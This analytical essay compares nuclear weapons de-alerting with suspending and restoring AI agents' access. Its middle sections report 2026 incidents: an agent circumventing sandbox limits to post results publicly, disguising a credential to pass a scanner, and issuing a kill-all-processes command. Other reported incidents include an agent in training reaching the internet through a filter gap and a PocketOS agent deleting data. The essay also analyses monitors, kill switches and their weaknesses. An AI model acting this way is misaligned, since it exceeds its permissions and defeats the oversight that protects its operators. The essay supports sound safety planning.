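As chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Colin Powell warned about removing nuclear weapons from ships, writing that loading them as tensions rose "could send an unintended and possibly exaggerated signal". Two years later, Bush ordered the weapons removed, and Powell carried out the order. Kristensen and McKinzie take this as evidence that worries about re-alerting give way once a president wants to act.

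That is partly right, but the United States also retired nearly all of the weapons afterwards, so it avoided the problem Powell described, that reloading them could send a misleading signal. The main exception was the nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, which the government decided in 1994 to keep ashore so that it could be put back on attack submarines.

The owners could also spare these weapons. With American submarines safe at sea, Karas saw little harm in leaving the bombers more exposed. Gregory Schulte, NATO's director of nuclear planning, said in 1993 that the alliance no longer needed shorter-range nuclear forces that could react "at a moment's notice", because the overwhelming threat had disappeared. Britain fits this pattern less well, because it put its only patrolling submarine on days of notice. It could do so because an enemy was unlikely to find the submarine, however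 long the crew took to prepare its missiles.

Later proposals went much further, covering the silo missiles and submarines at the centre of the American war plan, and officials now set conditions that Bush had ignored. In July 1994 an advisory group told Strategic Command that it had found no evidence of Russia abandoning its "traditional launch options". The group said at the outset that it was not proposing to stand down alert forces unilaterally. It also wanted the United States to be able to rebuild its forces within weeks or months if Russia became a threat again.

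In April 1998 the Pentagon's Defense Special Weapons Agency concluded that de-alerting would probably be as hard to negotiate as an arms control agreement. That October the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called unilateral steps counterproductive and recommended negotiating mutual ones. This advice is odd because Moscow had answered Bush's unilateral steps in about a week, but it makes more sense if the board thought silo missiles, unlike bombers, were too important to stand down on trust.

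The number of warheads on alert kept falling, mainly because treaties shrank the arsenals. In March 1998 General Habiger said the United States had a little over 2,300 warheads on alert, out of about 6,300 strategic warheads. He expected fewer than 1,000 on alert under START II and fewer than 700 under the treaty planned to follow it. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that about a third of the American force would have been on alert at each stage, so the remaining force would have been about as ready as before.

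### What lasted and what did not

Kristensen and McKinzie conclude that none of these steps proved destabilising, despite warnings at the time. This is fairly good evidence that an enemy will not attack just because some bombers are off alert. It is weak evidence about a race back to readiness. Some of the weapons had been scrapped, and neither Washington nor Moscow is known to have tried to return the rest to alert in a crisis before the study appeared in 2012.

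Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test. Nearly four years later, in January 2026, neither the United States nor Russia was keeping its bombers on alert. The bomber stand-down has lasted through a long period of hostility, even though it began without a signed agreement. But nobody yet knows how one side would respond if satellites showed the other loading its bombers.

Crews may also lose skills during long stand-downs. In 2007 a B-52 flew across the United States with six nuclear cruise missiles, and nobody realised they were on board. Such mistakes are plausibly more likely when an air force no longer handles armed bombers every day, though Kristensen and McKinzie do not blame the 1991 stand-down for the incident.

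The Pentagon's investigators recommended that the B-52 squadrons take turns concentrating on the nuclear mission. The air force added a fourth squadron so that one squadron could do this for six months at a time, and it later reported some of the highest readiness rates in the aircraft's history. The bombers stayed off alert, but the air force had improved its ability to return them to alert.

Once Russia had the money, it began to reverse the reductions it had made for lack of funds. Its submarines averaged about five patrols a year in the decade after 2002, and in early 2012 the head of its navy announced that constant patrols would resume that June. The missile forces planned to keep truck-mounted missiles in the field for almost twice as long as the year before. These changes would make more of Russia's weapons ready to fire while leaving fewer of them as easy targets.

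Negotiated limits were no more durable than unilateral ones. START II, signed in January 1993, would have limited each land-based missile to a single warhead. It collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States took the extra warheads off nearly all its silo missiles anyway, but Russia did not.

Woolf (2026) notes in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that the United States and Russia have had no legally binding limits on their nuclear forces since New START expired. Either country can now add warheads to missiles already on alert without breaking an agreement. The bombers' stand-down never depended on the treaty, so the treaty's end does not directly affect them.

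Woolf thinks that governments may have to rely more on informal norms where they once relied on treaties, and suggests they start by reissuing past statements about the dangers of nuclear competition. Bush's initiative was informal. A government can make or drop such a pledge in a day, although getting the weapons ready again takes longer. China and India, meanwhile, have moved towards higher readiness.

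### An agent that OpenAI withdrew and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew its staff's access to an AI agent and later restored it. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff had been using it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

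In one case, a user told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox limits, then posted the results publicly. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a system that approved or blocked single actions was likely to miss what the model was doing.

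OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long sessions, and trained this one to do better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause the work and ask the user to review it. The user can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of these cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and the command had no effect only because it timed out.

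OpenAI then restored access for a limited number of staff, with the monitor running. When it published its account several weeks later, on 20 July, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was already adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less.

This is a sensible order of work, and the monitor was in place before the model returned. The evidence that the model was safe to restore is weaker. OpenAI gives no figures for the recreated situations and admits that a model may not repeat a mistake when it faces the same situation again. Tests built from old failures are also poor at finding new ones.

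OpenAI had retrained the model while it was out of use. A missile that returns to alert is the same missile, so its crew can check it against the same manual. A company that restores an agent after changing its model, however, is partly deploying a new agent and should test it as it would any new agent.

The case is only a partial precedent for planned stand-downs. Only OpenAI's staff were using the model, and the company withdrew it because it had misbehaved. There is no well-documented case of a company withdrawing an agent's access because it did not need the agent for a while, and later restoring that access.

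### Three pauses in training

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies then halted some of their work on new models.

OpenAI began by stopping the riskiest jobs in its research systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company warned that its coming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" cyber threshold, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it announced the best-known part of the slowdown, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error to earn a reward) on the latest models it intended to release.

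OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company kept running smaller training jobs and tests during its two-week pause, partly to find out whether its largest planned run would be safe. That run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. Engineers moved safety research to the better-protected systems first, so it could restart before other work. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

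TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) noted that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had started or when it planned to resume its normal pace. Outsiders could therefore know that a slowdown had happened but not how much of it was over.

Anthropic announced its own pause around the beginning of September. Nolan reports that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. The security work it had begun in April had involved about 150 of its product engineers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an organisation for AI standards, welcomed both companies' pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

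OpenAI's second pause followed a failure of the safeguards it had built after the first. On 20 September an agent in training gained limited internet access through a gap in the network's filters, which its task did not permit. The Beijing News reporter 罗 (2026), in *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, writes that monitors noticed the activity within 15 minutes, but the training did not stop as the emergency plan required. Staff were confused about whether to pause it, and somebody shut it down by hand after two and a half hours.

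Nolan reported that OpenAI's thirty-minute pause was automatic, but OpenAI wrote only that staff "are expected to pause the activity". If they had paused it on 20 September, the agent would have stopped at least an hour and a half sooner. A second set of monitors should have caught this kind of connection, but it did not cover the agent's training environment.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its latest models, and any use of them with tools. The ban on tools presumably also stopped any agents staff were running on those models, which made this pause more like a stand-down than the earlier ones. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks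 but did not meet OpenAI's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test whether they can escape, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

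罗 reports that by mid-September OpenAI had found about two dozen cases of misbehaviour by its agents, and that a full review was going to take months. So OpenAI must have resumed training before it knew everything its agents had done. That may have been reasonable, since cutting off the internet should work against kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has found yet. But it meant OpenAI was relying heavily on a new barrier, weeks after an agent had found a hole in the previous one.

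Each company decided for itself when to resume. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. If OpenAI followed this procedure, the leaders who judged whether the safeguards were good enough were also accountable for what the delay cost the company.

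The three pauses halted training and testing, but not the agents that customers were already using. All three followed incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to work out what to restore while they were still finding out what had gone wrong. Bush and NATO had reduced readiness because they thought the danger of a sudden attack had receded, so they could choose which weapons to stand down and plan how to bring them back.

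### Thirty-five seconds to stop

By November OpenAI had built a faster way to stop its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains how Control Room stops a job. A running job repeatedly requests output from the model, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The software then refuses the job's next request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because of a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

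A faster switch would not have helped much on 20 September, because most of the two and a half hours passed before anyone used the existing one. When the risk is serious enough, OpenAI's monitors can now pause a job without waiting for staff to agree, which probably matters more than the switch's speed. Thirty-five seconds is still longer than the nine seconds the agent at PocketOS took to delete its owner's data.

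If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again, which engineers call failing closed. A nuclear planner could hardly accept the same arrangement, because an enemy could then disarm a missile force by attacking its command system. A research job stopped this way loses only time. The harm could be much greater for an agent that defends a network, since an intruder might shut down the defence by knocking out Control Room.

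Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking models offline and responding to emergencies. Customers who use OpenAI models in their agents still need their own way to stop those agents.

President George H. W. Bush could quickly take bombers off alert with an order, but crews would need days to reload them with weapons. An operator could presumably restart a stopped software job about as fast as it stopped, by restoring its permission to request output.

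Karas compares de-alerting to two gunslingers leaving their guns with the barkeeper before they play poker. If they quarrel, they can still fetch the guns, but by then they have had time to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for. Software agents that have been stood down can be reactivated almost at once, so any time to think must come from a rule that requires a delay.

### Planning the return

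Karas concluded from his study of missiles that "any de-alerting scheme should also have a well-considered re-alerting scheme". A company restoring an ordinary agent has no opponent to race, but it still benefits from this rule because it may well be in a hurry.

None of the 2026 pauses began with a published plan of this kind. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident, but did not say what evidence it would need. It gave a partial answer on 28 September, during its second pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

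Ideally, such a document would be a safety case, an argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, as engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a long-term aim, because a more capable model may behave in ways that nobody saw in the last one. A safety case for training a new model could be very long, but a page might be enough for restoring a single office agent, provided it explains what went wrong, what has changed, how the change was tested and what would lead the company to stop the agent again.

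Most nightly stand-downs need less than that. The software company can reissue its coding agent's credentials at nine every morning without asking anyone to write an argument. But if an engineer suspended the agent the previous afternoon because it did something strange, it should not come back automatically at nine. The company therefore needs a routine stand-down that ends at a set time and a separate one for incidents that lasts until a named person ends it.

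An emergency at midnight is the hardest case because that is when the pressure to restore everything at once is strongest. The company could issue a credential that covers only the failed service and expires after an hour. It could also require a second engineer's approval and a ten-minute wait before the credential works. Ten minutes would have been long enough to clear up the false alarms of 1979 and 1995, but it would be too long for an agent fighting off an intruder.

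A company can also return access in stages, as OpenAI did when it restored a limited way to run code before allowing riskier work. The coding agent might first regain the ability to read the live service, then to propose changes, and finally to install them. If something is still wrong, an engineer may notice it while the agent can do little harm.

Restoring an agent raises a problem that returning a missile to alert does not, because the agent may have stopped partway through a task. Suppose the coding agent was halfway through changing a database when it lost its credentials, and an engineer repaired the database by hand overnight. If the agent resumes where it left off the next morning, it may undo the repair. It should have to check the current state of the service before it changes anything, and cancel any instruction that no longer applies.

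Staff need practice at both stopping and restoring agents. OpenAI's staff had a rule for stopping the agent on 20 September and still hesitated, and the American air force had to give its B-52 squadrons regular turns at a job they no longer did every day. A company that stands its agents down every night gets some of this practice. If a credential is not restored in the morning or revoked in the evening, the company will probably find out during this routine. It still has to rehearse unscheduled incidents, when someone must decide whether to stop an agent in the middle of useful work.

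## Deciding when risk is low enough to stand down

Anyone who stands down a weapon or an agent has judged that the risk is low enough for now. In 1959 the US military created the Defense Condition system, or DEFCON, to tie readiness to such judgements. Its five levels run from DEFCON 5, the lowest state of readiness, to DEFCON 1, which means that nuclear war is imminent or has begun.

### Readiness that follows tension

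American leaders have raised the DEFCON level only a few times in response to a crisis. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates moved it from 4 to 3 in 1960, after a Paris summit collapsed over an American spy plane lost in the Soviet Union (Burr and Kimball, *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, 2022). The Kennedy administration put its strategic forces on DEFCON 2 during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American forces went to DEFCON 3 during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The level was 4 for most of the Cold War, according to *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009), the EastWest Institute's report on a seminar of American and Russian specialists.

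Tension mainly affected the readiness of the bombers. From 1959 to 1967, half of them were on fifteen-minute alert, and the share fell to a third when the Vietnam War used up crews and money. As Soviet submarines came closer to the American coast, bomber crews in the east first had to stay near their aircraft, then sit in them, then move them up to the runway. Between 97 and 99 per cent of the silo missiles were on alert in both calm and crisis. Advocates of de-alerting want to slow down these missiles, whose readiness depended least on tension.

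A readiness level is an unreliable guide to danger, because leaders have also raised readiness for other reasons. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly ordered a nuclear alert. Burr and Kimball explain it as an attempt to worry Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions, in which case readiness rose although the danger had not. The EastWest Institute instead attributes that year's higher alert to the possibility of a wider conflict between China and the Soviet Union. In 1973, with Nixon too drunk to take part, Henry Kissinger and the National Security Council ordered DEFCON 3 in response to a Soviet message that Burr and Kimball call a bluff.

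### Protection when danger is least

The strongest objection to making de-alerting depend on calm comes from Karas, who argues that leaders would probably re-alert in a crisis, when a mistaken launch is most likely. Podvig (2025), who studies Russian nuclear forces, also thinks false alarms could be much more dangerous in a crisis. Karas imagined a quarrel over ethnic Russians in a Baltic state that had joined NATO. Russia threatens to intervene, the United States tries to deter it, and more than one false alarm arrives while both expect war. If the two sides had re-alerted their forces early in the quarrel, de-alerting would no longer protect them when the false alarms came.

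The amount of protection lost depends on how much more likely a mistake is in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a model to estimate such risks in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. The model treats false alarms as random events with a steady average rate. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the steps that must go wrong, to trace how a false alarm could lead to war.

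A much simpler calculation is enough to show what is at stake. Let c be the share of time that two countries spend in crisis, and suppose a false alarm is k times as likely to cause a launch in a crisis as in calm. If de-alerting removes all the risk in calm periods and none in crises, the share of the total risk it removes is:

(1 − c) / (1 − c + kc)

If crises take up 2 per cent of the time and k is 10, de-alerting removes 83 per cent of the risk. If k is 100, it removes 33 per cent, and if k is 1,000, about 5 per cent. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the true values. Even the frequency of crises is hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* treats crises as roughly the periods of heightened nuclear alert and finds the historical record somewhat limited, with 1962 as the main American case. Karas is right about the direction of the effect, but the objection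 defeats the case for peacetime de-alerting only if leaders are far more likely to believe a false alarm in a crisis than in peacetime.

In the model, lowering alert levels part of the time reduced the risk of inadvertent war, according to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. But the summary advises against acting on this before someone has studied the effect on other risks, including deliberate war.

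Advocates would do better to propose keeping the weapons off alert during the crisis too, as Wright recommends for American silo missiles, than to rely on any estimate of k. Some participants in the EastWest Institute's seminar made the same point about any force that can survive an attack, arguing that it has no reason to join a re-alerting race.

Walter Slocombe, a former Pentagon policy chief, drew the opposite conclusion at the same seminar. He argued that nuclear preparations are least likely to deepen a crisis if nobody needs to make any, and that de-alerting would make them necessary. He agreed, however, that a race to mobilise is much less dangerous when neither side can gain much by winning it. The remaining disagreement is whether a president who could re-alert would refrain from doing so. Blair, the best-known advocate of de-alerting, left this open. Karas notes that Blair thought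 the weapons still on alert would be enough to deter Russia, but also said that in an emergency the rest "could be re-alerted in small or large numbers depending on the circumstances". A government that wants de-alerting to protect it in a crisis has to decide beforehand not to re-alert.

### Low need and low hazard

People who call the risk low may mean that fast action is unlikely to be needed (low need) or that the weapon or agent is unlikely to do harm (low hazard).

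In a crisis, a president is more likely to need a fast missile launch, but also more likely to believe a false alarm. Both are unlikely in calm times, so a government finds it easiest to stand its missiles down when this does least to reduce the risk of a mistaken launch.

Need and hazard are less closely linked for AI agents than for missiles, although neither the nuclear literature nor the literature on agents draws the distinction in these terms. A company that replaces the model inside its coding agent raises the hazard, because nobody yet knows how the new model behaves, but its need for the agent stays the same. An agent that only watches a network may be badly needed and almost harmless. During a break-in, though, need and hazard can rise together, as they do for missiles, because the company needs its defence agent more and an intruder may be feeding that agent false information.

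### Idle hours and working hours

An agent might need its credentials for 10 of the 168 hours in a week. Withdrawing them for the other 158 hours cuts the company's exposure by 94 per cent if harm is equally likely in any hour, but doesn't reduce it if harm arises only during the tasks that need the credentials. If harm is k times as likely in each of the ten hours as in each of the others, the share of exposure removed is 158 / (158 + 10k), the same calculation as for missiles. That is 61 per cent if k is 10 and 14 per cent if k is 100.

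The known incidents suggest that harm arises mainly while agents are working, rather than when they are idle and taking no actions. The agent at PocketOS was carrying out a task, and so were the OpenAI and Anthropic models that acted outside their limits in 2026. Parkinson and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub project could steer a coding agent into publishing its user's private code. The agent had to be working to read the instruction.

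A thief can still steal an idle agent's credentials, but a company would probably record that as ordinary theft, so lists of agent incidents may understate the danger while agents are idle. There are also far too few incidents to estimate k.

However, an agent may need a particular credential for only some of its working hours. PocketOS's agent was working in a practice environment and did not need the token it found. The GitHub agent did not need private code to summarise public fault reports. Suppose an agent works 50 hours a week, needs its production credentials for 10 of them, and is equally likely to cause harm in any working hour. Withdrawing the credentials whenever the current task does not need them removes 80 per cent of the exposure, while withdrawing them only when the agent is idle removes none. The incidents therefore support issuing credentials task by task more strongly than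 they support switching agents off in the evening.

### How much access agents leave unused

To do this calculation with real numbers, a company would need to know how many hours its agents use each permission. Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement for deployed agents in 2025 or 2026. The recent figures instead cover tool choice and excess access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which about half the agents often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, and their GitHub assistant had about 38 more tools than its task required. Noyan's filter removed 78 per cent of the access that agents held through their departments' roles, including some that they needed.

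Better-known figures are older and mostly concern people and conventional programs. The finding that cloud accounts use only 1 per cent of their permissions is from 2023. A 2022 study found that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privileges than they needed.

Surplus access is clearly common, and it would be surprising if agents were an exception. But these figures are all based on permissions or choices of tool, while the exposure calculation is based on hours, and an agent might use only one permission in a hundred but use it all day.

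A company could measure the hours from its own access logs. Parkinson and colleagues propose auditing those logs to find permissions an agent never uses, which could be removed, and ones it keeps borrowing, which could be made permanent. They caution that frequent use is evidence that an agent needs a permission, but does not show that the agent can safely hold it permanently.

### Weighing harm against delay

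A company deciding whether to stand an agent down can compare what it would gain and lose in an average day. The following rule is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning and does not come from either literature. The company should stand the agent down when:

h × f > n × L + w

Here h is the expected daily loss from harm the agent might do with full access, and f is the share of that loss the stand-down would prevent. On the other side, n is the daily chance that the company will need the agent to act fast while it is stood down, L is the extra loss from responding slowly, and w is the value of the work lost each day.

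Suppose h is $2,000, f is 0.6, n is 0.01, L is $50,000 and w is $400. The stand-down prevents $1,200 of expected harm a day and costs $500 in slow responses and $400 in lost work, for a net benefit of $300 a day. If n doubles to 0.02, the total cost rises to $1,400 a day, which exceeds the harm prevented, so the company should leave the agent running.

Standing down stops being worthwhile when n passes 0.016, or about one emergency every two months instead of one every hundred days. A company with only a few months of records could not tell those rates apart. It would do better to reduce L, the loss from a slow response, for instance by paying an engineer to be on call. If that halved L and the engineer cost less than $300 a day, standing down would still be worthwhile at twice the original n.

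The value of f is even less certain. In the credential example, f is about 0.6 if harm is ten times as likely in a task hour as in any other hour. If harm arises only during tasks that need the credentials, f is zero and standing down between those tasks is never worthwhile.

The company may also underestimate h by leaving out other people's losses, such as those of the car-rental businesses that depended on PocketOS. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst day could be, so a company that would not survive losing its data should give that possibility more weight than the rule does. For missiles, the rule gives almost no guidance, because both h and L include the harm from a nuclear war, and nobody can estimate how likely that war is in either case.

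### When a higher threat means less access

DEFCON makes weapons more available as the threat grows, but the American military has also used scales that can make its computers less available. Nextgov's *Cyberattacks spur new DOD warning system* (1998) describes five levels at Strategic Command called Information Operations Conditions, or INFOCONs. At higher levels, staff might disconnect systems from the internet and monitor all of them in real time.

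General Joseph Ralston extended the system to the whole Defense Department the following year. In *Information Operations Condition* (1999), he told commanders facing a limited attack to disconnect networks that were not critical to their mission. In a general attack, they were to isolate the systems that intruders had taken over and be ready to work by hand. Cutting a connection can be a defence because intruders can use it too, but Ralston warned that overdoing this could damage the commanders' own communications and help the enemy.

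U.S. Strategic Command's *Department of Defense DOD Information Operations Condition INFOCON System Procedures* (2006) shifted the system's focus from threats to readiness, and said that its measures should not lead to a "self-imposed denial of service". Raising the level now meant checking computers more often against a copy known to be sound. Administrators restored computers to that state every 180 days at the lowest level and every 15 days at the highest. Commanders could still block particular connections, but only as separate and narrow measures.

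The current American scale partly returns to the older idea. According to 2026 training material from the US Department of Defense, critical functions get priority at the top level, and users may lose some services.

A company could use both approaches with its agents. During a cyber attack, it could keep its defence agents running and stand down those that book travel or write marketing copy, since it can do without them and an intruder might be able to use them. It shouldn't set one alert level for every agent, because that would either shut down the defence agents or leave the travel agents connected. The company would also have to rank its agents by how critical they are before an attack, while there is time to settle disagreements.

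The 2006 approach suits the days before a busy period. If a shop expects to rely on its agents during a sale, it can use the week before to check that their permissions, tools and instructions still match an approved record.

### Who sets the level, and on what signals

Under Ralston's rules, the secretary of defense set the INFOCON level for the whole department, and a local commander could choose a stricter level but never a looser one. A company could copy this by letting any team restrict its own agents further while only the security staff could relax the limits. The team that uses an agent notices the work lost to restrictions every day but may never see the harm, so it is likely to want the agent to have more access than the company should allow. Parkinson and colleagues divide the decision similarly. An agent's owner sets its normal permissions and the most it may borrow, while the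 security staff decide which combinations no agent may hold.

Ralston asked commanders to consider military operations, technical evidence and intelligence together. An intrusion that did no damage might justify the normal level in peacetime and a much higher one in a crisis. Strategic Command later advised commanders who raise the level to say what would allow them to lower it again. It also advised them to raise the level at random from time to time, so that an enemy cannot infer their plans from it. Both practices would also help companies. A company that always stands its agents down at six o'clock, for example, gives attackers similar information about its plans.

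A company needs separate signals for how soon it will need an agent and how dangerous that agent may be. A newly published security flaw or a full queue of urgent repairs means the company may need an agent soon. The agent may be more dangerous than usual if it runs on a new model, has triggered an alert from a monitor or has recently had contact with untrusted web pages.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an automatic hazard signal for military agents. Software would score six aspects of human control from 0 to 1, including how closely an agent's interpretation of an order matches the operator's intent and how much its behaviour changes when someone corrects it. The lowest of the six becomes the overall score. Below 0.6, agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, they need approval for each action, and below 0.2 they may do nothing on their own initiative.

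Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. An enemy sends them false sensor data, and one drone only partly carries out an order to disregard it. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.58, and the drones may take only reversible actions for about five minutes, until the commander resets that drone's belief state.

Taking the lowest score is sensible, since good communication with a drone does not make up for its ignoring orders. But in the scenario the enemy lowered the score, and so could restrict the drones just before they were needed. Sahoo does not discuss this weakness. Any company whose agents stand down automatically when something looks suspicious has given attackers a similar opportunity. Someone should weigh how much an agent is needed before a hazard signal removes its last defensive powers.

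### Access that lapses unless someone renews it

Alert tends to continue because ending it takes a decision. The EastWest Institute observes that alert levels rose and fell during the Cold War but, once its early aftermath had passed, barely responded to much larger political changes. Wright quotes General Habiger as saying in 2016 that the armed services would not take missiles off alert until the president told them to, but could then do so within hours.

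Standing access for agents can persist in the same way. An employee who wants to withdraw a credential has to argue that nobody will need it, which is hard to prove. If the credential expires by default, an employee who wants to keep it has to name a task that requires it, which is usually easy when there is one. GitHub offers tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named projects. Expiry seems the better default for ordinary agents, because forgetting to renew access usually disrupts some work, while forgetting to withdraw it leaves the agent able to do harm.

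Letting access expire is riskier for a defence agent, because the access might lapse during an attack or an intruder might block the renewal. The company could let only the agent's most destructive powers expire and leave the rest in place until someone withdraws them.

Renewal can also become a formality if people approve every request. A program could reject any renewal that does not name an open task, and send a person only the requests that exceed what such tasks normally need.
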